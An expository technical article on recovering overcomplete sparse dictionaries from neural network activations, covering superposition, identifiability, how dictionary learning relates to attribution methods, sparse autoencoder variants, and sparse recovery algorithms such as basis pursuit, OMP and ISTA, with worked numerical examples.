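# Recovering an overcomplete sparse dictionary from a neural network's activations

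## Activations as mixtures of hidden features

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods for writing each vector in a data set as a weighted sum of a few elements from a larger collection, which the method learns from the same data. It developed in neuroscience and signal processing. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, have since adopted it to break a network's internal state into parts that a person might recognise.

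A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that makes up the state of this computation at one point, for one input (a single word in a sentence, say). It is a vector x with d coordinates, and in large language models d runs into the thousands. In some layers, interpreting x one coordinate at a time partly works. For example, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to neurons in image classifiers that respond to curves and little else. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and in language models a neuron with one clean meaning seems to be the exception.

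### Directions instead of coordinates

The alternative is to look for meaning in directions in activation space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each feature, a property of the input such as "is in French", by one direction. The activation is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Well-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. The vector for "king", minus that for "man", plus that for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

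The hypothesis requires only the last step, from feature strengths to activation, to be linear. A network may, for example, work out that a passage is French in a very nonlinear way. The hypothesis also leaves open what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and were not firmly committed even to the one they preferred, though they remark that "cat" and "car" look like features in a way that "cat plus car" does not. Dictionary learning needs a mathematical criterion for the intuition that one decomposition is the real one and that mixtures of its features are not themselves features.

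A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. When a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and the features are said to be in superposition. The overlaps can be small, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), a survey, restates a classical lower bound on the total overlap. For 512 unit-length directions in 256 dimensions, the bound implies a typical cosine of at least about 0.044 between any two of them. Each pair interferes only slightly, but if a great many features were active at once, their combined interference would obscure the individual features.

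Sparsity, the fact that most features are absent from most inputs, limits this interference. In a simple example from Shi and colleagues, two features share a single dimension with opposite signs, so that x = z₁ − z₂, and each is present (with value 1) independently with probability p. A decoder that reads positive values of x as the first feature and negative values as the second errs only when both are present, which happens with probability p², or one input in ten thousand at p = 0.01. The best linear decoder, by contrast, explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

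Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and reconstruct them, and found that the networks moved into superposition as the features became sparser. With dense features, the network kept only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. How far this carries over to large models is a separate question, and finding polysemantic neurons in them is not enough to answer it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie on perpendicular neuron axes, rotating them by 45 degrees makes each neuron polysemantic, since it now responds to both features, even though the feature directions remain perpendicular and there is no superposition.

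### The forward model and its inverse

Both hypotheses together give a model of how an activation comes about:

x = Dz + ε

Here D is the dictionary, a matrix with d rows and m columns. Each column is an atom, a candidate feature direction. The dictionary is overcomplete because m is greater than d. The vector z is the sparse code. It has m entries, almost all of them zero, and the non-zero entries give the strengths of the features present. The set of atoms with non-zero entries is the support, and k is its size. The noise, ε, is whatever the weighted sum of atoms leaves out. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed this model for the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, and required that no entry of z be negative.

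This is the forward direction, from features to activation. A researcher has to work in reverse. She runs the network on N inputs, records the activation for each, and stacks these as the columns of a matrix X. From X alone she wants to recover both D and the N codes. She does not know m either, which Elhage and colleagues list among the drawbacks of the approach. They also suggest that for a very large language model, X might have millions of rows and billions of columns, and the factorisation might have to be a thousand or more times larger.

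Sparsity reduces the number of unknowns. With d = 256 and m = 512, each activation supplies 256 numbers, but there are 512 coefficients to determine. If only five coefficients are non-zero, the unknowns are those five values and their positions, which are fewer than the 256 numbers supplied.

An inverse problem is the task of inferring causes from measurements. Following Jacques Hadamard, mathematicians ask whether such a problem has a solution, whether the solution is unique, and whether it is stable, meaning that a small error in the measurements causes only a small error in the solution.

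Whether a solution exists depends on how sparse the codes must be. Without a sparsity requirement, any D with d linearly independent columns can reproduce every x exactly. At the other extreme, every recorded activation could be its own atom, so that each code has a single non-zero entry. This fits perfectly but explains nothing, so m must stay far below N, which forces many activations to share the same atom. A solution then exists only if the activations lie close to sums of a few shared directions, and even then only approximately. The remainder ε can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) learned dictionaries of up to 34 million atoms from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by Anthropic. With fewer than 300 atoms active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance,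 so up to about a third of it may have stayed in ε.

Even when the dictionary is known, an activation does not determine a unique code if the codes are unrestricted. Since m exceeds d, there are non-zero vectors n with Dn = 0, and adding any multiple of n to z leaves x unchanged. For example, three unit-length atoms in a plane, 120 degrees apart, sum to zero, so the codes (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, −1) produce the same activation. Choosing the code with the fewest non-zero entries selects the first, but this rule does not always recover the correct code. When all three features are present in equal strength, the activation is zero, the same as when none is present, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

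Stability depends on how close the atoms are to one another. Suppose two atoms of length one are one degree apart and the true activation is the first atom alone. If an error of 0.01 is added at right angles to the first atom, toward the second, an exact fit assigns a strength of about 0.43 to the first atom and 0.57 to the second. Restricting the fit to a single atom does not help, because the disturbed activation is closer to the second atom, so an error of one per cent is enough to identify the wrong feature.

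### What the data leave open

When D is also unknown, goodness of fit cannot determine a unique set of atoms. For any invertible m × m matrix M, Dz = (DM)(M⁻¹z), so the dictionary DM with codes M⁻¹z fits every activation exactly as well as D with codes z. Elhage and colleagues make a related argument about the network itself. Multiplying all word embeddings by an invertible matrix and the weights that follow by its inverse leaves the model's outputs unchanged. They conclude that the coordinate axes of such a space are not special.

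Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) faced the same obstacle in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. They supposed that the embedding of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, such as the garment and the drawn match. But there are infinitely many ways to split a single vector into such a sum, even with known weights. They therefore treated all words at once, so that the garment sense of "tie" has to share an atom with "shoe" and "jacket", and allowed each word only a few atoms.

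Requiring sparse codes rules out most of the matrices M. Consider two features that never occur together, with codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let M be a rotation by 45 degrees. Both entries of each new code have size about 0.71. The fit is still perfect, but the number of non-zero entries has doubled, so a method that favors sparse codes will reject the rotated dictionary. In general, M remains possible only if M⁻¹ never makes a sparse code less sparse. If every code with one non-zero entry has to stay that way, each column of M⁻¹ can contain only one non-zero entry, and these entries fall in different rows because M⁻¹ is invertible. M can then only shuffle the coordinates and multiply each by a non-zero number. The same holds for codes with k non-zero entries, for any k below m, provided that M⁻¹ makes none of them less sparse.

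The argument depends heavily on that proviso. If two features always appear together, a rotation that mixes only those two leaves the number of non-zero entries unchanged, and the data give no reason to reject it. In an overcomplete dictionary, one can also add a different vector n to each code, which no single M captures. The argument therefore explains why sparsity helps but does not prove that the dictionary is unique. Proofs of uniqueness do exist, under conditions on the atoms and on the combinations in which they occur.

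Even at its best, recovery stops short of three things:

- the order of the atoms, since renumbering the columns of D and the entries of z together changes nothing;
- their scale, since one can double an atom and halve its coefficients;
- their sign, since one can flip both the atom and its coefficients, unless the model forbids negative coefficients.

Most methods set the scale by convention, fixing the length of each atom at one or doing something equivalent. Templeton and colleagues multiply each coefficient by the length of its atom inside the sparsity penalty, because a method could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the atoms to match. When atoms have length one, coefficients of 3 on one atom and 2 on another give the relative lengths of their contributions to x, but they do not mean that the first property is more fully present in the input than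 the second. Anyone comparing two dictionaries must first match up their atoms, since atom 17 in one need not correspond to atom 17 in the other.

The problem divides into two questions. The first, code identifiability, is whether each activation has a unique sparse code in a fixed dictionary. The second, dictionary identifiability, is whether the recorded activations together determine a single dictionary, up to the order, scale and sign of its elements.

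Either can hold without the other. Two perpendicular atoms in a plane give every activation a unique code, but if both features are always present, a rotated pair may fit the data just as well. Conversely, if the three atoms at 120 degrees almost always occur one at a time and never with negative strength, nearly all activations fall along three rays, and plotting them reveals the dictionary. The rare input on which all three features are equally strong still can't be decoded. Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish between reading a feature's value from a trained network's activation and identifying the direction that generated it, and evidence for the first does not establish the second.

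### Origins

Much of the recent work relies on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary together with an encoder that predicts each activation's code in a single pass. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it to decades of research on sparse coding, beginning with the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field. In 1996 Olshausen and Field learned a sparse code for patches of natural photographs and obtained atoms that looked like short oriented edges, much like the patterns to which cells in the primary visual cortex respond. Arora and colleagues applied the idea to 300-dimensional word embeddings, with about 2,000 atoms and at most five per word, and found that runs from different random starting points agreed on a large fraction of the atoms. Yun and colleagues, Olshausen among them, then learned one dictionary for all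 twelve layers of BERT, in which one atom responded to "left" in the sense of departing. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues gave a reason to expect overcomplete dictionaries and described finding them as a fairly standard sparse coding problem. Lee Sharkey and colleagues took up that suggestion the same year in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. On synthetic data with known features, their sparse autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely, but when the sparsity penalty was too weak, it missed the true directions even though it reconstructed the data well. Their results on a small language model differed enough from the synthetic ones that they drew no firm conclusion. In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, and separately Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, reported interpretable atoms from small language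 models. Eight months after the Anthropic paper, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet.

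## How dictionary learning differs from attribution

A dictionary describes what an activation contains, but not how much each part contributed to the network's output. Attribution methods, a separate family, are meant to measure that. They divide a model's output, or a change in it, among units the researcher chose beforehand, such as pixels, words or neurons, and give each unit a score.

Dictionary learning solves for the units themselves, and its standard objective has no term for the network's output. Replacing everything after the recorded layer would leave the activations, and therefore the dictionary, unchanged, but it could completely change the attributions.

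In computer vision, an attribution is usually a heatmap over the image. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on vision models, Fel (2024) reports that such heatmaps helped people find biases in simple settings but were of little use for understanding a model in complex ones. One explanation Fel explores is that a heatmap shows where in the image the evidence is but not what it is.

### Measuring a contribution

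Let f be the output of interest, written as a function of the units z₁, …, zₘ. The simplest score is gradient times input:

aᵢ = zᵢ · ∂f/∂zᵢ

The derivative is the slope of f at the actual input, so the score estimates how far the output would fall if unit i went to zero and the slope stayed constant along the way. The slope often changes, so the estimate can be wrong. Suppose f depends on a single unit z, equals z until z reaches 1, and stays at 1 after that. At an input where z = 2, the slope is zero, so the score is also zero, even though removing the unit would lower the output from 1 to 0.

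Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline z′, often zero, to the actual input:

aᵢ = (zᵢ − z′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂zᵢ(z′ + α(z − z′)) dα

In the same example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1, the whole output.

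These scores are complete, meaning that they sum to f(z) − f(z′), the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. By the chain rule, the integrands sum to the rate of change of f along the path, and integrating that rate gives the total change. Gradient times input is complete only for some functions, such as linear ones with no constant term. For f = z₁z₂ at the point (1, 1), it assigns 1 to each unit, which totals 2 although the output is 1. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero assigns one half to each. This equal split is partly a convention, since removing either unit alone reduces the output to zero.

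### One activation, two explanations

None of this helps if it is unclear what the units are. For example, with the atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2, the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, √2) both rebuild the activation x = (1, 1) exactly. If the output is w·x with w = (1, 0), it equals 1 in both cases.

Because the output is linear in the code, both formulas (with a zero baseline) give atom i the score zᵢ(w·dᵢ). All the credit goes to d₁ under the code (1, 1, 0) and to d₃ under (0, 0, √2), since √2 × 1/√2 = 1. Each set of scores sums to 1, as completeness requires.

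Completeness doesn't determine which explanation is correct, because the scores add up to w·Dz, which equals w·x for *any* code that rebuilds x. For every number t, the code (1 − t, 1 − t, √2t) also rebuilds x, and it splits the credit between d₁ and d₃ in the proportions 1 − t and t. Any ambiguity in the dictionary and the codes therefore carries over to the attribution. A rule that favors sparse codes would choose (0, 0, √2), which is right only if the network has a feature along d₃. If x arose from two features that happened to occur together, choosing the sparser code would give the wrong cause.

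The atom d₂ has the same coefficient as d₁ in the code (1, 1, 0), and a dictionary with neither d₂ nor d₃ could not rebuild x, yet d₂ contributes nothing to the output. Dictionary learning finds which atoms are present in an activation, while attribution measures how much they influence the output, so someone who wants to know both needs both methods.

### Attribution over learned concepts

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) made this division of labor explicit for image classifiers. Fel and colleagues split a network into a part that turns an image into an activation and a part that turns the activation into a class score. They show that several existing methods for finding "concepts" in the activations are dictionary learning under different constraints. Clustering by k-means allows one atom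 per activation, principal component analysis requires perpendicular atoms, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative entries in both dictionary and codes. Sparse autoencoders fit the same scheme. To score the concepts, they treat the class score as a function of the code and apply an attribution method to it. In their example photograph of a St Bernard, "grass" may be important for describing the activation but unimportant for recognising the dog.

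The choice of constraint affected both reconstruction error and stability. On the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier, principal components gave the lowest relative reconstruction error, 0.54, against 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. But when Fel and colleagues repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images, the principal components changed most, with an instability score of 0.38, compared with 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means. They chose NMF as a compromise and learned a separate dictionary for each class. These dictionaries become overcomplete only when pooled across classes.

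They also proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients and two methods that mask units all achieve the best possible results on three tests of faithfulness when applied at the second-to-last layer, where the class score is linear in the activation. One of these tests sets concepts to zero, starting with the most important, and records how quickly the score falls. The results are optimal only relative to the dictionary supplied, so even a perfect result is no evidence that the atoms are right. In the example above, the test removes d₁ first under one code and d₃ first under the other, and the output drops to zero immediately in both cases.

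People might also find learned atoms easier to recognise than neurons, which would be another reason to prefer them. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* with 481 online participants and two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. They selected 80 neurons from each model. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, used NMF to learn ten atoms from its layer's activations on those images, and kept the atom that was most often the strongest. Participants saw either neurons or atoms. In each trial, they looked at nine images that strongly activated the neuron or atom and nine contrasting ones, then decided which of two new images shared the pattern of the first nine. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

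For ResNet50, participants were right 83.5% of the time with atoms and 78.8% with neurons. They could solve some of these trials from the subject of the pictures alone, so Colin and colleagues ran the experiment again with contrasting images from matching or related categories. The gap widened, with participants right 85.1% of the time with atoms and 76.2% with neurons. For VGG16, the figures under the same control were 81.5% and 77.1%. The choice of units also affected the comparison between models. ResNet50 was significantly easier to interpret than VGG16 when participants saw atoms, but not when they saw neurons.

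The study used attribution to check that the atoms mattered to the model. Measured by gradient times input, the atoms were about as important to the class score as their matched neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more important in VGG16. The study is good evidence that learned directions can be more recognisable than neurons. However, ten atoms per layer is far from an overcomplete dictionary, and Colin and colleagues suspect that their control only partly removed the category shortcut. The study is weaker evidence that the atoms recover the model's individual features, because an atom that merges two features that usually appear together could still look coherent to a participant.

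### Tracing computations through a dictionary

In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues combined the two methods across many layers of a language model to find sparse feature circuits. Sparse autoencoders first convert activations at several places in the model into codes. Gradient-based attribution then estimates how much each entry of each code affects a chosen output, such as the model's preference for "are" over "is". The entries with large effects become the nodes of a graph, and attributions between them become its edges.

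Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs use transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one activation. The researchers fix certain nonlinear parts of the model, including its attention patterns, at their values on the prompt being studied. Each feature's input then depends linearly on earlier features, and the contributions along the edges add up exactly.

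Both methods have to deal with the part of the activation that the dictionary misses. If x = Dz + ε and the output is w·x, then

w·x = Σᵢ zᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·ε

and the last term belongs to no atom. Both kinds of graph therefore include separate error nodes. These show how much of the output the atoms fail to explain, but they give no warning of a merged atom. If the dictionary explains the activation (1, 1) by d₃, the error is zero and the graph names d₃ as the cause.

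### Atoms that match but never fire

The opposite mistake is to assume that the model uses a recovered direction. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit from July 2026, Bal tested for this by intervening in a toy model with known features. The model compressed 32 synthetic features, each absent 95% of the time, into eight dimensions and then reconstructed them. It learned to keep 22 features and drop the ten least important. Bal trained sparse autoencoders with 128 atoms on the eight-dimensional activations, using an encoder that keeps only the k largest coefficients. Bal used k = 4 to get a good dictionary and k = 13 to get a deliberately poor one.

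The usual way to score recovery is to find the atom closest in direction to each true feature and accept the match if the absolute value of their cosine is at least 0.90. Bal added two interventions. For ablation, he presented a feature alone, set the matched atom's coefficient to zero, and compared the drop in that feature's reconstructed value with the average change in the other features. For steering, he left the feature out, forced the atom on, and checked whether the feature's value rose.

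The abstract reports that up to 77% of the features passing the 0.90 bar in the poor dictionary were "causally inert", meaning the matched atom never fired when the feature was present. That figure needs correcting because it is 17 of all 22 matched pairs, and the text identifies only one of the 17 as having passed the bar. A later run with stricter control of random variation gives a better count. In the poor dictionary, 18 features passed, and three of their atoms never fired. In the good dictionary, all 22 passed, and two of their atoms never fired despite absolute cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998.

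The toy model had stored features 1 and 8 in almost exactly opposite directions, and the autoencoder had learned one atom for the line they share. Coefficients in this autoencoder cannot be negative, so the atom always fired for feature 1 and never for feature 8. The other silent match in the good dictionary, and all three in the poor one, arose the same way. The scoring rule was partly at fault because it ignored the sign of an atom, even though d and −d are different atoms when coefficients are non-negative.

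The model did use these directions. Pushing the activation along the negative of the shared atom raised feature 8's output about 310 times as much as it moved the other features on average. So "inert" describes how the autoencoder encodes the activation and is little evidence of how the model uses the direction. The toy model reconstructs every feature it keeps, so it has no direction like d₂ above, which is represented but not used by the rest of the computation.

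Bal also checked a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an early language model, against 83 hand-written concepts. The concepts' true directions in this model are unknown, so he estimated each one from eight prompts with the concept and eight without, and lowered the cosine threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and for one of them the atom never fired. Seven is too few to estimate how often this happens, but a high cosine doesn't guarantee that an atom fires, and checking whether it does takes little work.

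### Letting the computation shape the dictionary

If a dictionary can include directions that the model ignores and miss ones that it relies on, a natural remedy is to take the model's computation into account when learning the dictionary. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) worry in *Features that Make a Difference* that an autoencoder trained only on activations may find features of the data set rather than of the model. They found that the effect of a disturbance on GPT-2's predictions could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the disturbance's direction, but reconstruction error counts all errors of the same length equally.

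Their gradient sparse autoencoder changes which atoms may enter the code. An ordinary encoder of this type keeps the k atoms with the largest coefficients zᵢ. Olmo and colleagues instead rank the atoms by

zᵢ + β zᵢ |dᵢ · ∇L|

where L is the model's prediction loss, ∇L is its gradient at the activation, and β sets the weight of the second term. Apart from that weight, the second term is the size of the atom's gradient-times-input score, so attribution now helps to determine the units. The training objective is still reconstruction.

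On one layer of GPT-2 small, with k = 32, 34% of the atoms had stopped firing, against 43% in the ordinary version, and predictions from the reconstructed activations were slightly better. The largest difference was in steering. Adding an atom's direction to the activation raised the probability of the words the atom points toward by more than five times as much, on average, as in the ordinary version. Olmo and colleagues attribute this to there being fewer atoms with no effect, since the most influential atoms looked similar in both versions.

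That makes the atoms better for controlling the output, which is also what the ranking favors. The experiments include no test against known features. A conceptual drawback is that the gradient depends on the rest of the text, including the actual next word, so two identical activations can receive different codes.

End-to-end sparse autoencoders, which Dan Braun and colleagues proposed in 2024, are trained to match the model's output distribution instead of reconstructing its activations. Their atoms may still not resemble the model's own features, since a reconstruction could produce the same output through different computations. Olmo and colleagues note that these atoms seem less influential than those of ordinary sparse autoencoders, and cite a hypothesis that end-to-end autoencoders exploit regions of activation space that the model's activations do not normally occupy.

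Another method led by Braun, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), splits all the network's weights, rather than its activations, into a sum of components. For each input, gradient attributions select the few components on which the output seems to depend, and training pushes those components to reproduce the output by themselves while staying simple. A component can span several layers, unlike an atom in a single layer's dictionary. The method recovered known mechanisms in toy models, but Braun and colleagues did not show that it works on a large language model. They listed the amount of computation it needs and its sensitivity to training settings as obstacles.

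Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, published in August 2026, look for a quantity that does not depend on the choice of atoms at all. They treat a transformer's layers as steps in time, so that each activation x_ℓ leads to the next, x_ℓ₊₁, together with an input u_ℓ that attention brings in from other words. They then choose a list of functions of the activation, Ψ, on which a layer acts approximately linearly:

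Ψ(x_ℓ₊₁) ≈ AΨ(x_ℓ) + Bu_ℓ

This technique, named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman, moves the nonlinearity into Ψ. If T is an invertible matrix, replacing Ψ with TΨ turns A into TAT⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. This kind of change of coordinates therefore leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, although it prevents us from using goodness of fit to identify a set of atoms.

Dhor and Chen prove that one can estimate these eigenvalues with an error that shrinks like n^(−1/2) in the number of samples n. The main condition, closure, is that passing any function in the list through a layer must give a combination of functions already in the list. The measured exponent was −0.506 on the language model Qwen3-8B-Base, close to the predicted −0.5, but only −0.286 on GPT-2 small.

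They also argue that sparse autoencoders give different features on different runs because their training objective does not require closure. The theorem alone does not support this, because it shows that closure is enough to identify the eigenvalues but does not show that a dictionary without closure must be ambiguous. Uniqueness proofs for sparse dictionaries rely on other conditions.

The eigenvalues do not come with interpretable components either. Dhor and Chen tested the associated directions in GPT-2 small on a well-studied task, where the model must identify who receives something in a sentence with two names. Removing eight of these directions reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 25%, while removing eight principal components reduced it by 60%.

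They also tested closure directly by training sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small with a penalty for violating it. With the number of active atoms fixed at 32, the disagreement between eigenvalues estimated from two halves of the data fell by 41%. Reconstruction became somewhat worse, and the share of atoms in use dropped from 77% to 58%. The dictionaries also became less reproducible, with the average cosine similarity between an atom and its closest counterpart from another random start falling from 0.526 to 0.428.

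## Finding which features are active when the dictionary is known

Suppose a researcher already has the true dictionary D and lacks only the code of one activation x. She looks for the code with the fewest non-zero entries that reproduces the activation:

minimise ‖z‖₀ subject to x = Dz

Here ‖z‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in z. If the support were known, finding the coefficients would be ordinary linear algebra, so the difficulty is choosing the support. A dictionary of 512 atoms has about 290 billion subsets of five atoms and about 3 × 10²⁰ subsets of ten, far too many to try one by one.

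Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, so a fast method that works for every dictionary is unlikely to exist. Such a method would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems, and nobody has found one for any of the hardest of these. In exact cover, which is one of the hardest, we are given a list of triples drawn from d objects and must decide whether some of the triples together contain every object exactly once. This becomes a sparse coding problem if each triple is an atom with ones in its three coordinates and zeros elsewhere, and x is the vector of all ones. Each atom is nonzero in only three coordinates, so any code for x needs at least d/3 atoms, and d/3 are enough only if the chosen triples do not overlap. Finding the sparsest code would therefore show whether an exact cover exists.

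This is a worst-case statement. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews results showing that when the atoms overlap little and the code is sparse enough, the sparsest code is unique and fast methods find it.

### When the sparse code is unique

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them with non-zero weights equals zero. If the spark exceeds 2k, each activation has at most one code with k or fewer non-zero entries. Suppose two such codes, z and z′, reproduce the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, which is fewer than the spark, so it must be zero and the two codes are the same.

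The condition is also necessary. If some 2k or fewer atoms are linearly dependent, then a weighted sum of some of them, with nonzero weights, equals zero. Moving half the terms to the other side gives two different k-sparse codes for the same activation.

Bruckstein and colleagues point out that the spark makes it easy to check a proposed answer. A code that reproduces x exactly with fewer than spark/2 atoms is the sparsest, regardless of how it was found. The spark can be at most d + 1, and randomly drawn atoms reach that value with probability one. For 512 random atoms in 256 dimensions, codes are therefore unique up to k = 128. For a non-random dictionary, however, computing the spark also requires a search through subsets of atoms.

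The mutual coherence μ is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine between any two different atoms. For atoms of length one,

μ = max |dᵢ · dⱼ| over all i ≠ j

A low coherence implies a high spark. Suppose p atoms are dependent, and let d₁ be the one with the largest weight in absolute value, n₁. Taking the dot product of the weighted sum with d₁ shows that n₁ must be cancelled by p − 1 other terms, each of size at most |n₁|μ. Hence (p − 1)μ ≥ 1, and the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. Every k-sparse code is therefore unique if

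k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

This bound appears in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003), which extended earlier work on dictionaries made of two orthogonal bases.

The coherence bound is often lower than necessary. For 512 atoms in 256 dimensions, even a coherence at the lower limit of about 0.044 guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 11. Random atoms typically have a coherence a little under 0.3, which guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 2, although their spark guarantees it up to k = 128.

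### Three atoms in a plane

The three unit-length atoms at 120 degrees show how much a non-negativity constraint can add. Any two are linearly independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3 and the general theorem covers only k = 1. The coherence is 1/2, so the coherence bound is k < 1.5, which also allows only k = 1.

With signed coefficients, uniqueness fails at k = 2 because any two atoms span the plane, so each pair can reproduce any activation. For example, since d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, adding the same number to all three coefficients leaves the activation unchanged. The activation x = 2d₁ + d₂ therefore has three two-atom codes: (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2).

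Only the first of these codes is non-negative. In general, each activation has exactly one non-negative code with at most two atoms, because non-negative combinations of two neighbouring atoms fill the cone between them, and the three cones cover the plane and meet only along the atoms. Subtracting the smallest entry of any exact code from all three entries gives this non-negative code.

The model still has to satisfy the sparsity assumption. If all three features were active with strengths (3, 2, 1), the activation would again be 2d₁ + d₂, and the decoder would return (2, 1, 0). This is the sparsest non-negative code, but it gets all three strengths wrong and misses the third feature.

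### The restricted isometry property

The spark rules out exact ties between sparse codes but allows near ties. The restricted isometry property (RIP) rules out both. A dictionary has this property at order s, with constant δₛ < 1, if

(1 − δₛ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most s non-zero entries. Any s atoms then behave almost like perpendicular ones, in that the length of the activation is close to the length of the code. Setting s = 2k guarantees uniqueness, because the difference between two k-sparse codes cannot map to zero. It also keeps the activations of clearly different codes apart.

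For a single pair of unit-length atoms, the constant is the absolute cosine between them, so δ₂ = μ. The property becomes more useful at higher orders. A random dictionary has it with high probability when the number of dimensions d is at least of order k log(m/k). This lets k grow nearly in proportion to d, while coherence arguments, as Shi and colleagues note, only cover k up to order √d when features greatly outnumber dimensions.

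Verifying the property for a particular dictionary requires checking every set of s atoms. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) therefore defines a weaker version that covers only the combinations observed in the data and can be measured on trained autoencoders.

### Basis pursuit

Basis pursuit replaces the count of non-zero entries by the sum of their absolute values, the L1 norm:

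minimise ‖z‖₁ subject to x = Dz

This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Writing z as u − v, with u and v non-negative, and minimising the sum of all their entries turns it into a linear programme, which standard software can solve.

The three atoms show why the L1 norm favors sparse codes. The exact codes for x = d₁ are (1 + t, t, t), where t is any real number. Moving t away from zero reduces the absolute value of the first entry by at most |t| but adds a total of 2|t| to those of the other two, so the L1 norm is smallest for the sparse code (1, 0, 0). Minimising the sum of squares would instead give (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), with every atom active.

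For x = 2d₁ + d₂, signed basis pursuit returns (1, 0, −1) instead of (2, 1, 0), because its absolute values sum to 2 rather than 3. If the features are non-negative, that answer is wrong, and adding the constraint z ≥ 0 restores the correct code. The choice of constraint can therefore matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) builds the support one atom at a time. It starts with an empty support and a residual r equal to x, then repeats four steps:

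1. Compute the dot product of every atom with r.
2. Add the atom with the largest absolute dot product to the support.
3. Refit all coefficients on the support by least squares.
4. Set r to x − Dz.

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) stops after choosing k atoms or when the residual is small enough. Refitting the coefficients after each choice makes the residual perpendicular to every atom already chosen, so OMP never chooses the same atom twice. If it chooses a wrong atom early, that atom stays in the set, because OMP has no step for removing one.

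In the running example, the dot products of the atoms with x = 2d₁ + d₂ are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The second feature is present with strength 1, but its dot product is zero because interference from the first feature cancels it. A non-negative version of OMP, which uses only positive dot products, selects d₁ first. The residual is then 0.5d₁ + d₂, whose dot product with d₂ is 0.75. The algorithm adds d₂, refits and returns the coefficients (2, 1, 0). In the signed version, two atoms tie at each step, so it may return the wrong pair.

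In *Greed is Good* (2004), Tropp gave a single condition under which both OMP and basis pursuit find the correct code. For every atom outside the true support, the least-squares approximation using atoms inside the support must have absolute weights that sum to less than one. This always holds when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, so the coherence bound that guarantees a unique answer also guarantees that these two fast methods find it. The condition fails for the support {d₁, d₂} in the plane, because d₃ = −d₁ − d₂ and the absolute weights sum to two.

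### ISTA and FISTA

Real activations rarely satisfy x = Dz exactly, so many methods trade reconstruction error against sparsity:

minimise ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The number λ sets the price of sparsity. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) usually starts from z = 0 and repeats the update

z ← S(z + Dᵀ(x − Dz)/L)

The part inside the brackets takes a step that reduces the reconstruction error. Setting L to at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD prevents the step from overshooting. The function S then moves each entry toward zero by λ/L and sets any entry within that distance to zero. If codes must be non-negative, S instead subtracts λ/L from each entry and sets negative results to zero.

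For the three atoms, L = 1.5. With λ = 0.15 and x = 2d₁ + d₂, the non-negative version gives (0.9, 0, 0) after one pass, so it misses the second feature. The second pass subtracts the estimated contribution of d₁, compares the remainder with the atoms, and gives (1.2, 0.2, 0). The updates converge to (1.7, 0.7, 0). The support is correct, but the penalty lowers both coefficients by 0.3. A researcher can undo this bias by refitting the coefficients on the support without the penalty.

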